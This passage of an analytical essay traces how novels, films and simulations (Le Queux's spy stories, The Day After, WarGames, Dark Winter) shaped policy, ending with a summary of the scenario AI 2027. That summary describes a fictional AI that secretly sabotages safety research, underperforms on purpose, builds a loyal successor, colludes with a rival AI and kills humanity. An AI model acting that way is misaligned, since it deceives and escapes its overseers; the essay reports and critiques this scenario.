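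Le Queux next wrote about espionage. *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) is a set of adventure stories, but in the preface he presents them as based on fact and claims that more than 5,000 German agents were at work in Britain. A weekly newspaper serialised the stories and offered readers £10 for information about spies. Readers sent in many letters about foreign waiters, barbers and tourists with cameras.

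Some of these letters reached the government through James Edmonds, an army officer who ran the small War Office section responsible for secret service. Edmonds knew Le Queux, who passed on what his readers sent him. In March 1909 the government asked a committee under Richard Haldane, the war secretary, to find out how much foreign spying was going on. Edmonds, its main witness, reported 5 cases of suspected German espionage in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909.

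The rise from 5 to 47 in a single year was in reports of suspected spying, most of which came from members of the public. Edmonds acknowledged that many had come in only after newspapers took up the subject. One concerned a cyclist near Portsmouth who was looking at a map, swore in German when someone nearly ran into him, and explained that he was studying at Oxford for the Church. If spy stories make people more likely to report Germans as suspicious, the number of reports can rise even when the number of spies does not.

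Lord Esher, a member of the committee, privately thought Edmonds a silly witness, but the committee concluded that Germany had an extensive spy system in Britain. On its advice, the government set up the Secret Service Bureau in October 1909, with one army officer and one naval officer. Their branches later became MI5, which works against foreign spies in Britain, and MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad.

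German naval intelligence did have a small number of agents in Britain, mostly watching ports and dockyards, and British courts convicted several before the war. But the German army, which would have carried out any invasion, had no network there. In August 1914 the police arrested about twenty suspected agents, a tiny fraction of the 5,000, and historians still argue about how many of them had done any spying.

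Le Queux's influence is unusually easy to trace. His readers' reports were part of the committee's evidence, so his stories could influence members who had never read them. The decision to create the Bureau has rival explanations, including the naval race with Germany, which caused a panic about battleships that same spring, and Edmonds's own wish for a proper counter-espionage service. Britain would probably have created something similar within a few years anyway, but the stories helped Edmonds get it in 1909. They also helped persuade ministers, wrongly, that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain.

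A two-officer bureau was a sensible response to a small spying problem, even if the evidence for the problem was bad. The new secrecy law, which followed the committee's request for stronger legislation, is harder to defend. The Commons passed the Official Secrets Act in a single afternoon in August 1911, during a crisis with Germany over Morocco. Ministers presented it as a measure against spies, but it also made it a crime for an official to reveal almost any government information without permission, however harmless. That part stayed in force until 1989. Governments had wanted to stop leaks for years, and ministers had dropped an earlier bill in 1908 after newspapers objected. The fear of spies, which Le Queux had done much to spread, made the 1911 law easy to pass.

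### How ABC made The Day After

Brandon Stoddard, who ran the film division of the American television network ABC, decided to make *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how Stoddard wanted to show ordinary people instead of the president's bunker and the war rooms. He set the film in and around Kansas City, which had missile silos nearby.

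The reading list that ABC sent out with its press release suggests that *The Day After* was political, although ABC's Brandon Stoddard called it apolitical. The film's writer, Edward Hume, had relied on disarmament literature and studies of how destructive a nuclear war would be. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to "call Ronald Reagan a liar". He was referring to officials who had said that a nuclear war would be survivable. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, had recommended sheltering in a hole covered with doors and earth, and said, "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it."

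The Defense Department would help with *The Day After* only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war. The film-makers refused and went without its help, but they were cautious in other ways. Overpeck says they dropped a reference to the American Pershing II missiles soon to go to West Germany, although the finished film still includes a line about Pershing launchers. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, adds that ABC took Meyer off the film after a very slow first cut, and that the network's edit then accidentally blamed the Soviets, which Meyer came back to fix.

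Both sides of the nuclear debate used *The Day After* before ABC broadcast it. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the growth of nuclear arsenals, obtained early copies and organised viewing parties, and one of them said ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Jerry Falwell, a conservative preacher, demanded airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence. ABC kept its list of advertisers secret for fear of a boycott, and reportedly sold 30-second slots for less than the $135,000 it had asked.

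Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found support for the nuclear freeze unchanged after *The Day After* was broadcast on 20 November 1983. He concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and the response to it, but that the film didn't change the terms of the debate.

### From Reagan's diary to the 1987 treaty

The better-known claim is that the film changed Ronald Reagan's mind and so led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

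Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls the film a turning point for foreign policy. It also quotes Reagan's next remark, that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Reagan already had a deterrent and was enlarging it at the time.

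Reagan's next diary entry about the film, on 18 November, supports the claim even less. He wrote that everyone in the White House knew the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why current policy was right. George Shultz, the secretary of state, did this on ABC straight after the broadcast, telling viewers that nuclear war was unacceptable and that America had nuclear weapons only to prevent their use. Two days later Reagan said publicly that he had learned nothing new from the film. His government went ahead with the Pershing missiles, and Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on its foreign policy.

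Craig makes the best case for the film's influence on policy. By early 1984 Reagan's speeches had become much more conciliatory and his officials were looking for ways to talk to Moscow, a shift historians call the Reagan reversal. Craig credits it to the events of autumn 1983, including the film. But he also says that Reagan had privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along and that Reagan's staff had hidden this. If so, the film may have made an existing wish more urgent, but it didn't convert him.

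In the same diary entry of 18 November, Reagan called a military briefing on the complete American plan for nuclear war "a most sobering experience". He wrote in his memoirs that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the one in the ABC film, and that some people at the Pentagon still claimed such a war was winnable.

The comparison is perhaps the best evidence that the film affected how he thought. A president who had never seen a nuclear war used a film to make sense of a war plan, which is close to what Daniel and Musgrave mean by a synthetic experience. But he published the comparison seven years later, and the briefing would have been sobering even without the film.

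Able Archer is another candidate. This NATO exercise in early November 1983 simulated the use of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. They put forces in Poland and East Germany on high alert. Craig describes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, in a hospital bed with a trembling finger on the nuclear suitcase. That goes well beyond the Soviet documents cited by The Nation, according to which senior figures were afraid "to varying degrees". It isn't clear how much Reagan knew at the time, but he wrote on 18 November that the Soviets were paranoid about being attacked and that America should tell them nobody intended to do so.

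The treaty originated in Reagan's proposal of November 1981, two years before he saw the film, that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. But the Americans lacked a Soviet leader who would agree. Talks broke down in November 1983, days after the broadcast, and made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that year and in Reykjavik in 1986, and they signed the treaty in December 1987.

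Reagan would probably have agreed to the treaty even if he hadn't seen the film, since Gorbachev was accepting roughly what Reagan had asked for in 1981. But the film may have helped to make Reagan readier to talk in 1984, when many of his advisers were reluctant. In The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet similarly thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but counts it as one factor among many in Reagan's change of approach.

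Admirers of *The Day After* often cite a telegram that its director, Nicholas Meyer, called a myth in a 2010 interview. The Nation reported, without giving a source, that the administration cabled Meyer after Reykjavik, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." Meyer said the sentiment came from a friend's letter. No one has shown that the White House credited him.

A second story has a similar weakness. Meyer has said that Reagan's official biographer, Edmund Morris, told him of seeing Reagan upset only once, after the screening. But Morris wasn't appointed until 1985, so he probably learned of Reagan's reaction from the diary. If so, his account isn't independent evidence.

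### A House of Dynamite and the interceptors

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which Netflix released in October 2025, follows American officials through the minutes after radar picks up a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago. Nobody knows who fired it. The army launches two interceptors from Alaska, and both fail. An official explains that an interceptor has a 61 per cent chance of hitting its target, and the defence secretary asks whether $50 billion has bought them a coin toss.

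The Pentagon objected to the figure. In an internal memo that Bloomberg obtained, the Missile Defense Agency accepted that the failure made for good drama but said that real interceptors had hit their targets in 100 per cent of tests for more than a decade. The screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, stood by his script.

The film's figure and the Pentagon's describe the same test record over different periods. Interceptors have hit the target in roughly six out of ten tests since 1999, which is close to the film's 61 per cent. The Pentagon counted only the four tests from 2014 onwards, all of which succeeded. If the true chance of a hit were 61 per cent, four successes in a row would still happen about 14 per cent of the time (0.61⁴), so the recent tests are encouraging but can't rule out the film's figure. The tests are also easier than a real attack because the crews know that a target is coming.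 However, engineers have fixed some of the faults behind the early failures, so the older tests may understate how well the current interceptors work.

If each interceptor has a 61 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that both of two interceptors miss is about 15 per cent, and the chance that all of four miss is about 2 per cent. The outcome in the film is therefore unlucky but plausible. However, a viewer who hears "61 per cent" and then watches both interceptors fail may conclude that the system almost never works.

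The memo shows that defence officials noticed the film and prepared an answer to it. There is no good evidence that the film has changed a decision. President Trump ordered work on a much larger missile shield in January 2025, nine months before the release, so that policy can't have come from the film. Bigelow wanted people to talk about reducing nuclear arsenals, but someone who sees two interceptors miss could just as reasonably ask for more interceptors.

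### Why Le Queux had the most effect

Of the four, only Le Queux can be tied to a particular government decision, although he was the least accurate. Chesney changed how politicians argued about invasion, but his story's link to the manoeuvres and forts may be coincidental. *The Day After* moved Reagan, by his own account, but the main evidence connecting it to the 1987 treaty is that the treaty came afterwards. *A House of Dynamite* has so far prompted a rebuttal but no known change in policy.

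Le Queux had practical advantages unrelated to the truth of his stories. An official in the right job already wanted the measure they seemed to call for. The measure was cheap, nobody important opposed it, and no foreign government had to agree. Reducing the danger of nuclear war, the hope behind *The Day After*, depended on the Soviet Union as well as on Reagan. Chesney wanted an expensive army from a government that was trying to save money.

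Le Queux's readers also sent in reports that officials could treat as evidence, which viewers of a nuclear war film can't do. When reports of some danger suddenly increase, officials should therefore find out what the people making them have been reading. Edmonds gave Haldane's committee that information, but the committee still drew the wrong conclusion.

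## Films, novels and exercises on hacking and germ attacks

Four months before Reagan watched *The Day After*, he saw *WarGames*. Within days he asked a general whether its plot was possible, and fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. Bill Clinton asked a similar question about the novel *The Cobra Event*. The smallpox exercise Dark Winter instead gave officials an estimate of how fast the disease would spread, and specialists still argue about that estimate.

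### WarGames and the 1984 computer directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager has his computer dial phone numbers until another computer answers. He thinks he has found a games company, but he has reached a military machine that can launch America's nuclear missiles, and the game he starts nearly causes a real war. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willard Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, who told them that the risks in their story were real. BRG's *Nervous System* describes how Ware had been warning since 1967 that a network is only as secure as its least secure part. Anyone who got into the unclassified part of a military network might therefore reach the secrets on the rest of it.

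New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on the weekend it came out. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he was meeting cabinet members and congressmen at the White House on 8 June 1983 when he put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

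Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey came back a week later and said "the problem is much worse than you think." In Kaplan's account, the president's question led to a series of memos and studies that ended with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive set up a senior group to oversee the security of the government's computers and communications, and gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

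Reagan saw the film, asked about it almost immediately and signed the directive afterwards. The test of influence also depends on whether the decision was already in preparation, and to some extent it was. The government had had a policy on protecting telecommunications, PD/NSC-24, since 1977. A draft of its replacement, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note of 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid, who worked for the National Security Council, had convened a small group to rewrite the 1977 policy. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared.

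The cover note also says that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial. If the film influenced the policy, it most likely did so through the addition of computers. But neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames* or the president's question, and there are other good explanations for the addition. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), says that the traditional distinctions between telecommunications and computer systems had begun to disappear. If so, a policy that protected only telecommunications no longer made much sense.

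Congress's auditors, the GAO, also pressed for action. In October 1983 they testified that federal agencies could lose more data as they moved more of it onto computers, and that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to a summary of *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). That summer the press had also covered the 414s, young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

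Even without the film, Reagan's government would probably have issued a computer security policy within a few years. Kaplan's account suggests the film sped it up, and the dates fit. To confirm this, historians would need a memo from summer 1983 connecting de Graffenreid's group with Vessey's answer.

The policy also dealt with a different danger from the one in the film. A later, undated draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, mentions terrorists and criminals but focuses mainly on foreign intelligence services. This focus suited the NSA, which knew a lot about foreign spies and stood to gain authority over other departments' computers. Many members of Congress disliked giving the NSA that authority, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that made a civilian agency responsible for unclassified federal computers. In July 1990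 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive, which the National Security Council (1992) later released in part.

### The Cobra Event and President Clinton

Richard Preston wrote *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction bestseller about Ebola, before his novel *The Cobra Event*. In the novel, a lone terrorist who wants to reduce the world's population releases an engineered virus in New York that makes its victims mutilate themselves. Preston thanked more than a hundred experts, including officials in the Clinton administration, and wrote in a preface that the science was "real or based on what is possible". But Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, had reportedly advised him to replace anthrax, his original choice, with a less plausible superbug. According to *Time*, experts quickly dismissed the idea that such a virus could exist.

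A molecular biologist recommended the novel to Clinton in 1997 at Renaissance Weekend, a retreat for prominent people, according to *Germs*, Crowley's review of the book of the same name by Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad. Clinton was soon asking friends, cabinet members and even Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, what they thought of it. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes Miller, Engelberg and Broad's account of how Clinton took John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, aside after a meeting on another subject and asked whether the plot was plausible.

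In April 1998 Clinton met a group of scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism. Martha Crenshaw, a terrorism scholar quoted by Time, wrote that he held the meeting because he had read the novel. The government then began to stockpile vaccines and medicines for use after an attack, and expanded its research. By January 1999 Clinton was talking about spending several hundred million dollars on research alone. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction and asked whether this was "any way to make public policy".

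Clinton gave his own account of how he became interested in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents. He told the two *New York Times* reporters first about the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993, the Tokyo subway, Oklahoma City and the American embassies in Africa, then about the size of the old Soviet chemical and biological programmes, and only then about novels. He said he had found *The Cobra Event* interesting, especially when Preston named his sources, which "seemed fairly credible to me". He had also read a novel about terrorists shutting down telephone networks, but couldn't remember its title. He said of such novelists, "sometimes they're right; sometimes they're wrong."

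The record supports Clinton in citing real attacks ahead of the novel, although any president would have reason to play down a thriller's influence on public spending. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In 1996 Congress passed a law, co-sponsored by Senator Sam Nunn, to prepare American cities for chemical and biological attacks. Preston's novel came out in 1997, so it can't have started the policy.

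The novel may have shifted Clinton's attention from chemicals to germs. The Tokyo attackers had used a chemical, and he told the reporters that a chemical attack would be horrible but finite, whereas a biological one could spread. He also imagined terrorists hiring "a genius scientist" to alter anthrax so that no known treatment would work, an idea fairly close to Preston's. But he might just as easily have got it from his scientific advisers, who knew that Soviet laboratories had worked on germs as weapons. Nobody can separate the two sources now, because he asked the advisers about the novel after reading it.

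Clinton told Miller and Broad that people "probably shouldn't be too worried" about an attack in the very near term, but that some group was highly likely to use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years. He said he would be the happiest man on Earth if, in twenty years, critics could say, "Clinton was a kook; nothing happened." In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an American army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. Clinton was right about the danger, although he had pictured a terrorist group. The stockpile was ready when the letters arrived.

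### How Dark Winter worked

Hamre left the government in 2000 to run the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. There he proposed an exercise in which former senior officials would respond to a germ attack. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account, names the main designers as Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research company. O'Toole had already written a fictional outbreak for a medical journal. Her *Smallpox* (1999) begins with a hospital sending home students in their twenties because they seem to have flu.

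The exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Nunn, who had left the Senate, played the president. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists, including Miller, questioned the president at a mock press conference. About sixty other people watched.

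Over two days the players held three meetings of the National Security Council, set about a week apart in December 2002. At the first they learned of a smallpox outbreak in Oklahoma City, with suspected cases in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country had only 12 million usable doses of vaccine, so they decided to vaccinate patients' contacts and keep some doses for the armed forces. By the second meeting 2,000 people were ill in 15 states, 300 had died, and food was running short. By the third there were 16,000 cases and the vaccine had run out. The players then asked for a worst-case forecast, which was three million infected and a million dead by early February, according to Duffy's (2003) detailed account in a magazine about self-sufficient living.

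Some of the problems the players met didn't depend on this forecast and would arise in an outbreak of almost any size. Keating and the federal officials quarrelled over who controlled vaccine and quarantine, and CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* quotes him as refusing to let the president "make our states leper colonies". The players also found that hospitals had no spare capacity.

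### The assumption that each patient would infect ten others

The worst-case forecast depended heavily on how many people each patient would infect, which the designers assumed to be ten. The attackers infect 3,000 people in three shopping malls, those people infect 30,000, and so on. The table shows how the size of each later generation of cases changes with the assumed rate, if that rate stays constant.

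| People infected by each patient | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

Cutting the rate from ten to three makes the fourth generation 37 times smaller.

The designers took their figure from outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973, when travellers brought smallpox back to countries that had got rid of it. Duffy explains that they started with 34 outbreaks, picked the 24 that had occurred in winter, when smallpox spreads best, and then chose the six most like their scenario. In those six, the next generation had between 10 and 19 cases, so the designers considered ten a conservative estimate. But choosing six of the 34 outbreaks made the result depend on their judgement of which ones were similar.

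Other experts used much lower figures. Two years before the exercise, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) said that a patient seldom infected as many as five other people. A few months after the exercise, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues modelled an attack for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (2001). They assumed that each patient would infect three others, and called even that rate "notably higher than most historical averages". They found that the assumed rate affected the size of the outbreak more than anything else in their model.

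The fullest review of the European and North American outbreaks, *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), came too late for the exercise or the vaccination programme. It examined 51 outbreaks after 1945. In the median outbreak, each original patient infected two people, with a range from none to 38. The median was one when doctors recognised the disease in the original patient and five when they missed it, rising to 15 in hospitals. In 1970 a man with smallpox and an unusual cough infected 19 people at a hospital in Meschede, Germany, including a visitor who had only walked into the lobby by mistake.

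The European figures may also be too low for modern America. Most of those populations had been vaccinated in childhood, but the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972. The designers assumed that only 20 per cent of Americans were still immune. Elderd's main statistical estimate from New World outbreaks was that each patient would infect 7.1 people if nobody was immune and nobody tried to stop the spread, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.0 to 15.3. Estimates from the Old World were higher. If a fifth of the population were immune, 7.1 would fall to about 5.7. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) also argued that planners should prepare for an aerosol attack or an engineered virus, which could behave differently from the natural disease.

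A rate of ten is therefore defensible for the first days, when people don't know they are infected and doctors mistake smallpox for flu. It is much harder to defend for the third and fourth generations, because by then the whole country would know about the outbreak. J. Michael Lane, who had run the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, pointed out that most patients can't pass on the virus until they have symptoms, and by then usually feel too ill to get out of bed. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate them "totally unrealistic".

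O'Toole and Inglesby assumed lower transmission rates in their next smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, in January 2005. According to the assumptions published by the Center for Health Security (2022), each first-generation patient infects three people and each second-generation patient infects an average of 0.25. At those rates, 3,000 initial cases would lead to 9,000 new cases and then 2,250, so the outbreak would already be shrinking.

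The anthropologist Ronald Barrett criticised the exercise for a different reason in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (2006). The designers had drawn partly on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, which began with a pilgrim who infected 11 people. Barrett pointed out that Kosovo had 5 per cent of the country's people but 71 per cent of the cases. Its mostly Albanian population had few clinics, and in some villages up to 30 per cent of people were unvaccinated. None of the 37 passengers on the pilgrim's bus or the 21 people in his household caught the disease. Barrett concluded that poor health services had made the outbreak worse, and that an exercise about terrorists distracted officials from this. His argument supports spending on ordinary clinics, which would also help against diseases that nobody spreads on purpose.

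### From the exercise to the vaccination programme

Nunn described Dark Winter to a House committee on 23 July 2001, a month after playing the president in it. He said the exercise had been only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Barrett writes that participants also briefed the vice-president and the national security adviser, and that these briefings brought support for a national vaccination campaign. His only source is SourceWatch, a volunteer-edited website, so the claim needs better evidence. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to the exercise several times.

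In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a smallpox vaccination programme that was compulsory for some of the armed forces and voluntary for civilians. The civilian part aimed to reach 10.5 million people in phases, starting with health workers. According to Scientific American, the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, of which Dark Winter was the most severe. No published record shows officials using the transmission rate of ten to calculate the target. They probably encountered it as part of the forecast of a million deaths, which is much easier to remember than the rate itself.

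The attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters and the approaching war with Iraq are much stronger explanations for the programme. American officials suspected Iraq of keeping smallpox virus, and the briefings in Dark Winter had hinted that Iraq was behind the simulated attack. The officials' suspicion turned out to be wrong, as did Le Queux's claim about thousands of German spies, but nobody has shown that the government got the suspicion from the exercise.

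The CDC had also ordered 40 million new doses of vaccine before the exercise, which Meltzer and colleagues later judged adequate if each infected person infected three others. After the anthrax letters, the government ordered enough for every American. The exercise may have made officials keener to have a large stockpile, but they were more likely responding to the letters.

Only about 40,000 civilians had the vaccine, roughly one in every 260 people the programme was meant to reach. Many health workers thought that smallpox posed little danger and that the vaccine posed some. The vaccine kills one or two in every million people who receive it for the first time, so the full programme might have killed 10 to 20 people. That would be a risk worth taking if an attack was at all likely, but hard to justify otherwise. The result was close to what Lane had wanted, which was to vaccinate around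 40,000 emergency workers and, after an attack, anyone who had been near a patient.

### Asking about the plot and accepting the number

Vessey could answer Reagan's question about *WarGames* without relying on the film, by finding out whether outsiders were able to get into military computers. If they weren't, the matter could have ended there. The film's unrealistic computer and improbably lucky teenager didn't affect the answer.

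Barrett notes that the players in Dark Winter didn't know the assumptions behind the exercise, and O'Toole herself presented the forecasts to them during the game. They therefore couldn't debate whether three million cases was a sensible figure, only how to respond to it. Hiding the assumptions makes an exercise more realistic, since a real president wouldn't know the transmission rate either, but a real president could ask someone like Lane for a second opinion. Outsiders were able to criticise the assumptions after the designers published them in 2002. By then Nunn had testified, and officials were using the exercise to argue for preparation.

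In all three cases the story reached leaders inclined to take it seriously. Reagan was a former actor who enjoyed describing films, Clinton had worried about terrorism for years, and Bush's officials had just lived through the anthrax attacks. Each also had experts to consult and a remedy already in preparation. The NSA supplied a draft policy, Clinton's scientists could recommend a stockpile, and a manufacturer was already under contract to make smallpox vaccine. A leader who has only been frightened by a film has to ask someone to devise a policy, and the fear usually fades before the policy is ready.

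Some of the experts had helped to create the stories. Ware had advised the writers of *WarGames*, officials from Clinton's administration had helped Preston, and O'Toole and Inglesby went on advising governments about the danger they had dramatised. Their involvement is a good reason to think the stories were technically informed. But a president who asks his experts whether a novel is plausible may be asking people who helped to write it. They can tell him whether the plot is possible, but he should get an independent estimate of how likely it is.

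In Annie Jacobsen's recent *Biological War: A Scenario*, an accident at a Russian laboratory releases an engineered plague, and the United States eventually collapses. Liptak, who reviewed it, hopes it will reach the right officials and do more good than Preston's novel did. He highlights the book's claim that American disease surveys don't include homeless people, so an outbreak among them could go unnoticed for days. A health department could check that claim and, if it is right, fix the surveys without deciding whether the rest of the plot is likely.

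## Three AI scenarios that reached governments and markets

Three fictional scenarios about the near future of AI, published in 2025 and 2026, quickly found important readers. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had read *AI 2027* within two months of its publication in April 2025. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo about an economic collapse in 2028, and software shares fell the next day. *Europe 2031*, published that June, describes a Europe that loses control of its own affairs, and members of the European Parliament were soon reading it. All three assume that AI will keep improving fast, but they describe very different disasters.

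### The plot of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AIs that are good at AI research, so that each one helps build the next. A "progress multiplier" measures this help. In early 2026 it is 1.5, meaning a week's work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

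Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast as normal (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5).

OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, has far fewer chips. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. They use an employee's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of it from each of some 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. The White House then puts soldiers and intelligence officers on OpenBrain's security team. An official could check whether a real AI company would notice such a theft, as General Vessey checked whether the break-in in *WarGames* could really happen.

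The other half of the plot concerns the AIs' goals. OpenBrain trains its models to follow written goals and rules, including honesty. But most of the training rewards completing difficult tasks, and the company can't tell an honest model from one that only seems honest, except in a few areas where it can check the answers. By September 2027 Agent-4 cares about doing AI research and gaining influence, and not at all about people. It secretly sabotages the safety research that might expose it. An older model notices that Agent-4 does better at some of this research when random noise disrupts its workings, which suggests that it has been underperforming on purpose.

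In October someone leaks the safety team's warning to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a committee with the company's leaders to oversee the project. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

### The two endings

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials over by ordinary means, such as giving them excellent advice and trading favours in Congress. AI 2027 deliberately gives it no hypnotic powers of persuasion. In 2029 Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with China's equally disloyal AI, which the two present to their governments as a peace treaty. In 2030 their joint successor kills everyone, in the passage Pinker quotes.

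In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Engineers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, question them separately about their past research and catch them contradicting each other. They then build a replacement, Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that people can read its reasoning. Safer-1 is a much weaker researcher, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70, and America loses its lead. The president responds by shutting down the AI projects of the next five American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

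This ending is happier, but the authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in it. A committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials ends up in charge of a superintelligence. In early 2028 the president turns down a compromise with China because he thinks America can win outright. The two countries don't sign a treaty until that summer, after superintelligence has arrived, and they do so largely on terms the AIs have worked out between themselves. Neither ending includes an agreement to pause before that point. In the first ending, China offers a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

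### The forecasts behind the dates

The authors ran about 25 exercises while writing and published separate research on when AI would reach each stage, how fast it would improve afterwards and what goals it might have. Part of their case was Kokotajlo's record. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes how he wrote detailed internal reports at OpenAI about how the race might unfold, then left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In his 2021 scenario, written more than a year before ChatGPT, he got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. That is a good reason to take him seriously about the next few years of ordinary progress, but a weaker reason to trust his account of what happens after AI overtakes people, because nobody has a record of forecasting that.

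The first forecast is for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. In the story it arrives in March 2027. AI 2027 based this date on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of coding tasks AIs can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027 projected that if the trend continued to speed up, AIs could reliably do tasks that take a person years by March 2027.

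AI 2027's date depended less on the trend that METR had measured than on the expectation that it would accelerate. An AI that could do a one-hour task in March 2025 would reach 64-hour tasks two years later if the length doubled every four months. That is less than two weeks of full-time work. To reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, the length would have to double eleven times in those two years, or roughly every nine and a half weeks. AI 2027's median date for the superhuman coder moved back by a year and a half in July 2025, and that December a corrected graph replaced one in which a curve had been generated incorrectly.

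Even before publication, the authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the story, as Pinker points out. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, that the overall timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

The forecast for later progress is harder to check. For each step from one kind of AI to the next, the authors estimated how long people would take without AI's help, then shortened that time to account for the help. If a step would take people five years and AI makes the work ten times faster, it takes six months. This method takes the story from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a superintelligence in December, nine months later. But the authors think progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they show, so the nine months could be nearly four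 years or less than two months. A government could pass laws, negotiate and change its mind in four years, but it probably couldn't hold even a first hearing in two months.

The story also depends on a technical guess that from March 2027 OpenBrain's models will think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors say that if models at that stage still reason mostly in honest English, disloyalty will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

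### Would defences stand still?

In a July 2025 response, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted much of this for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves.

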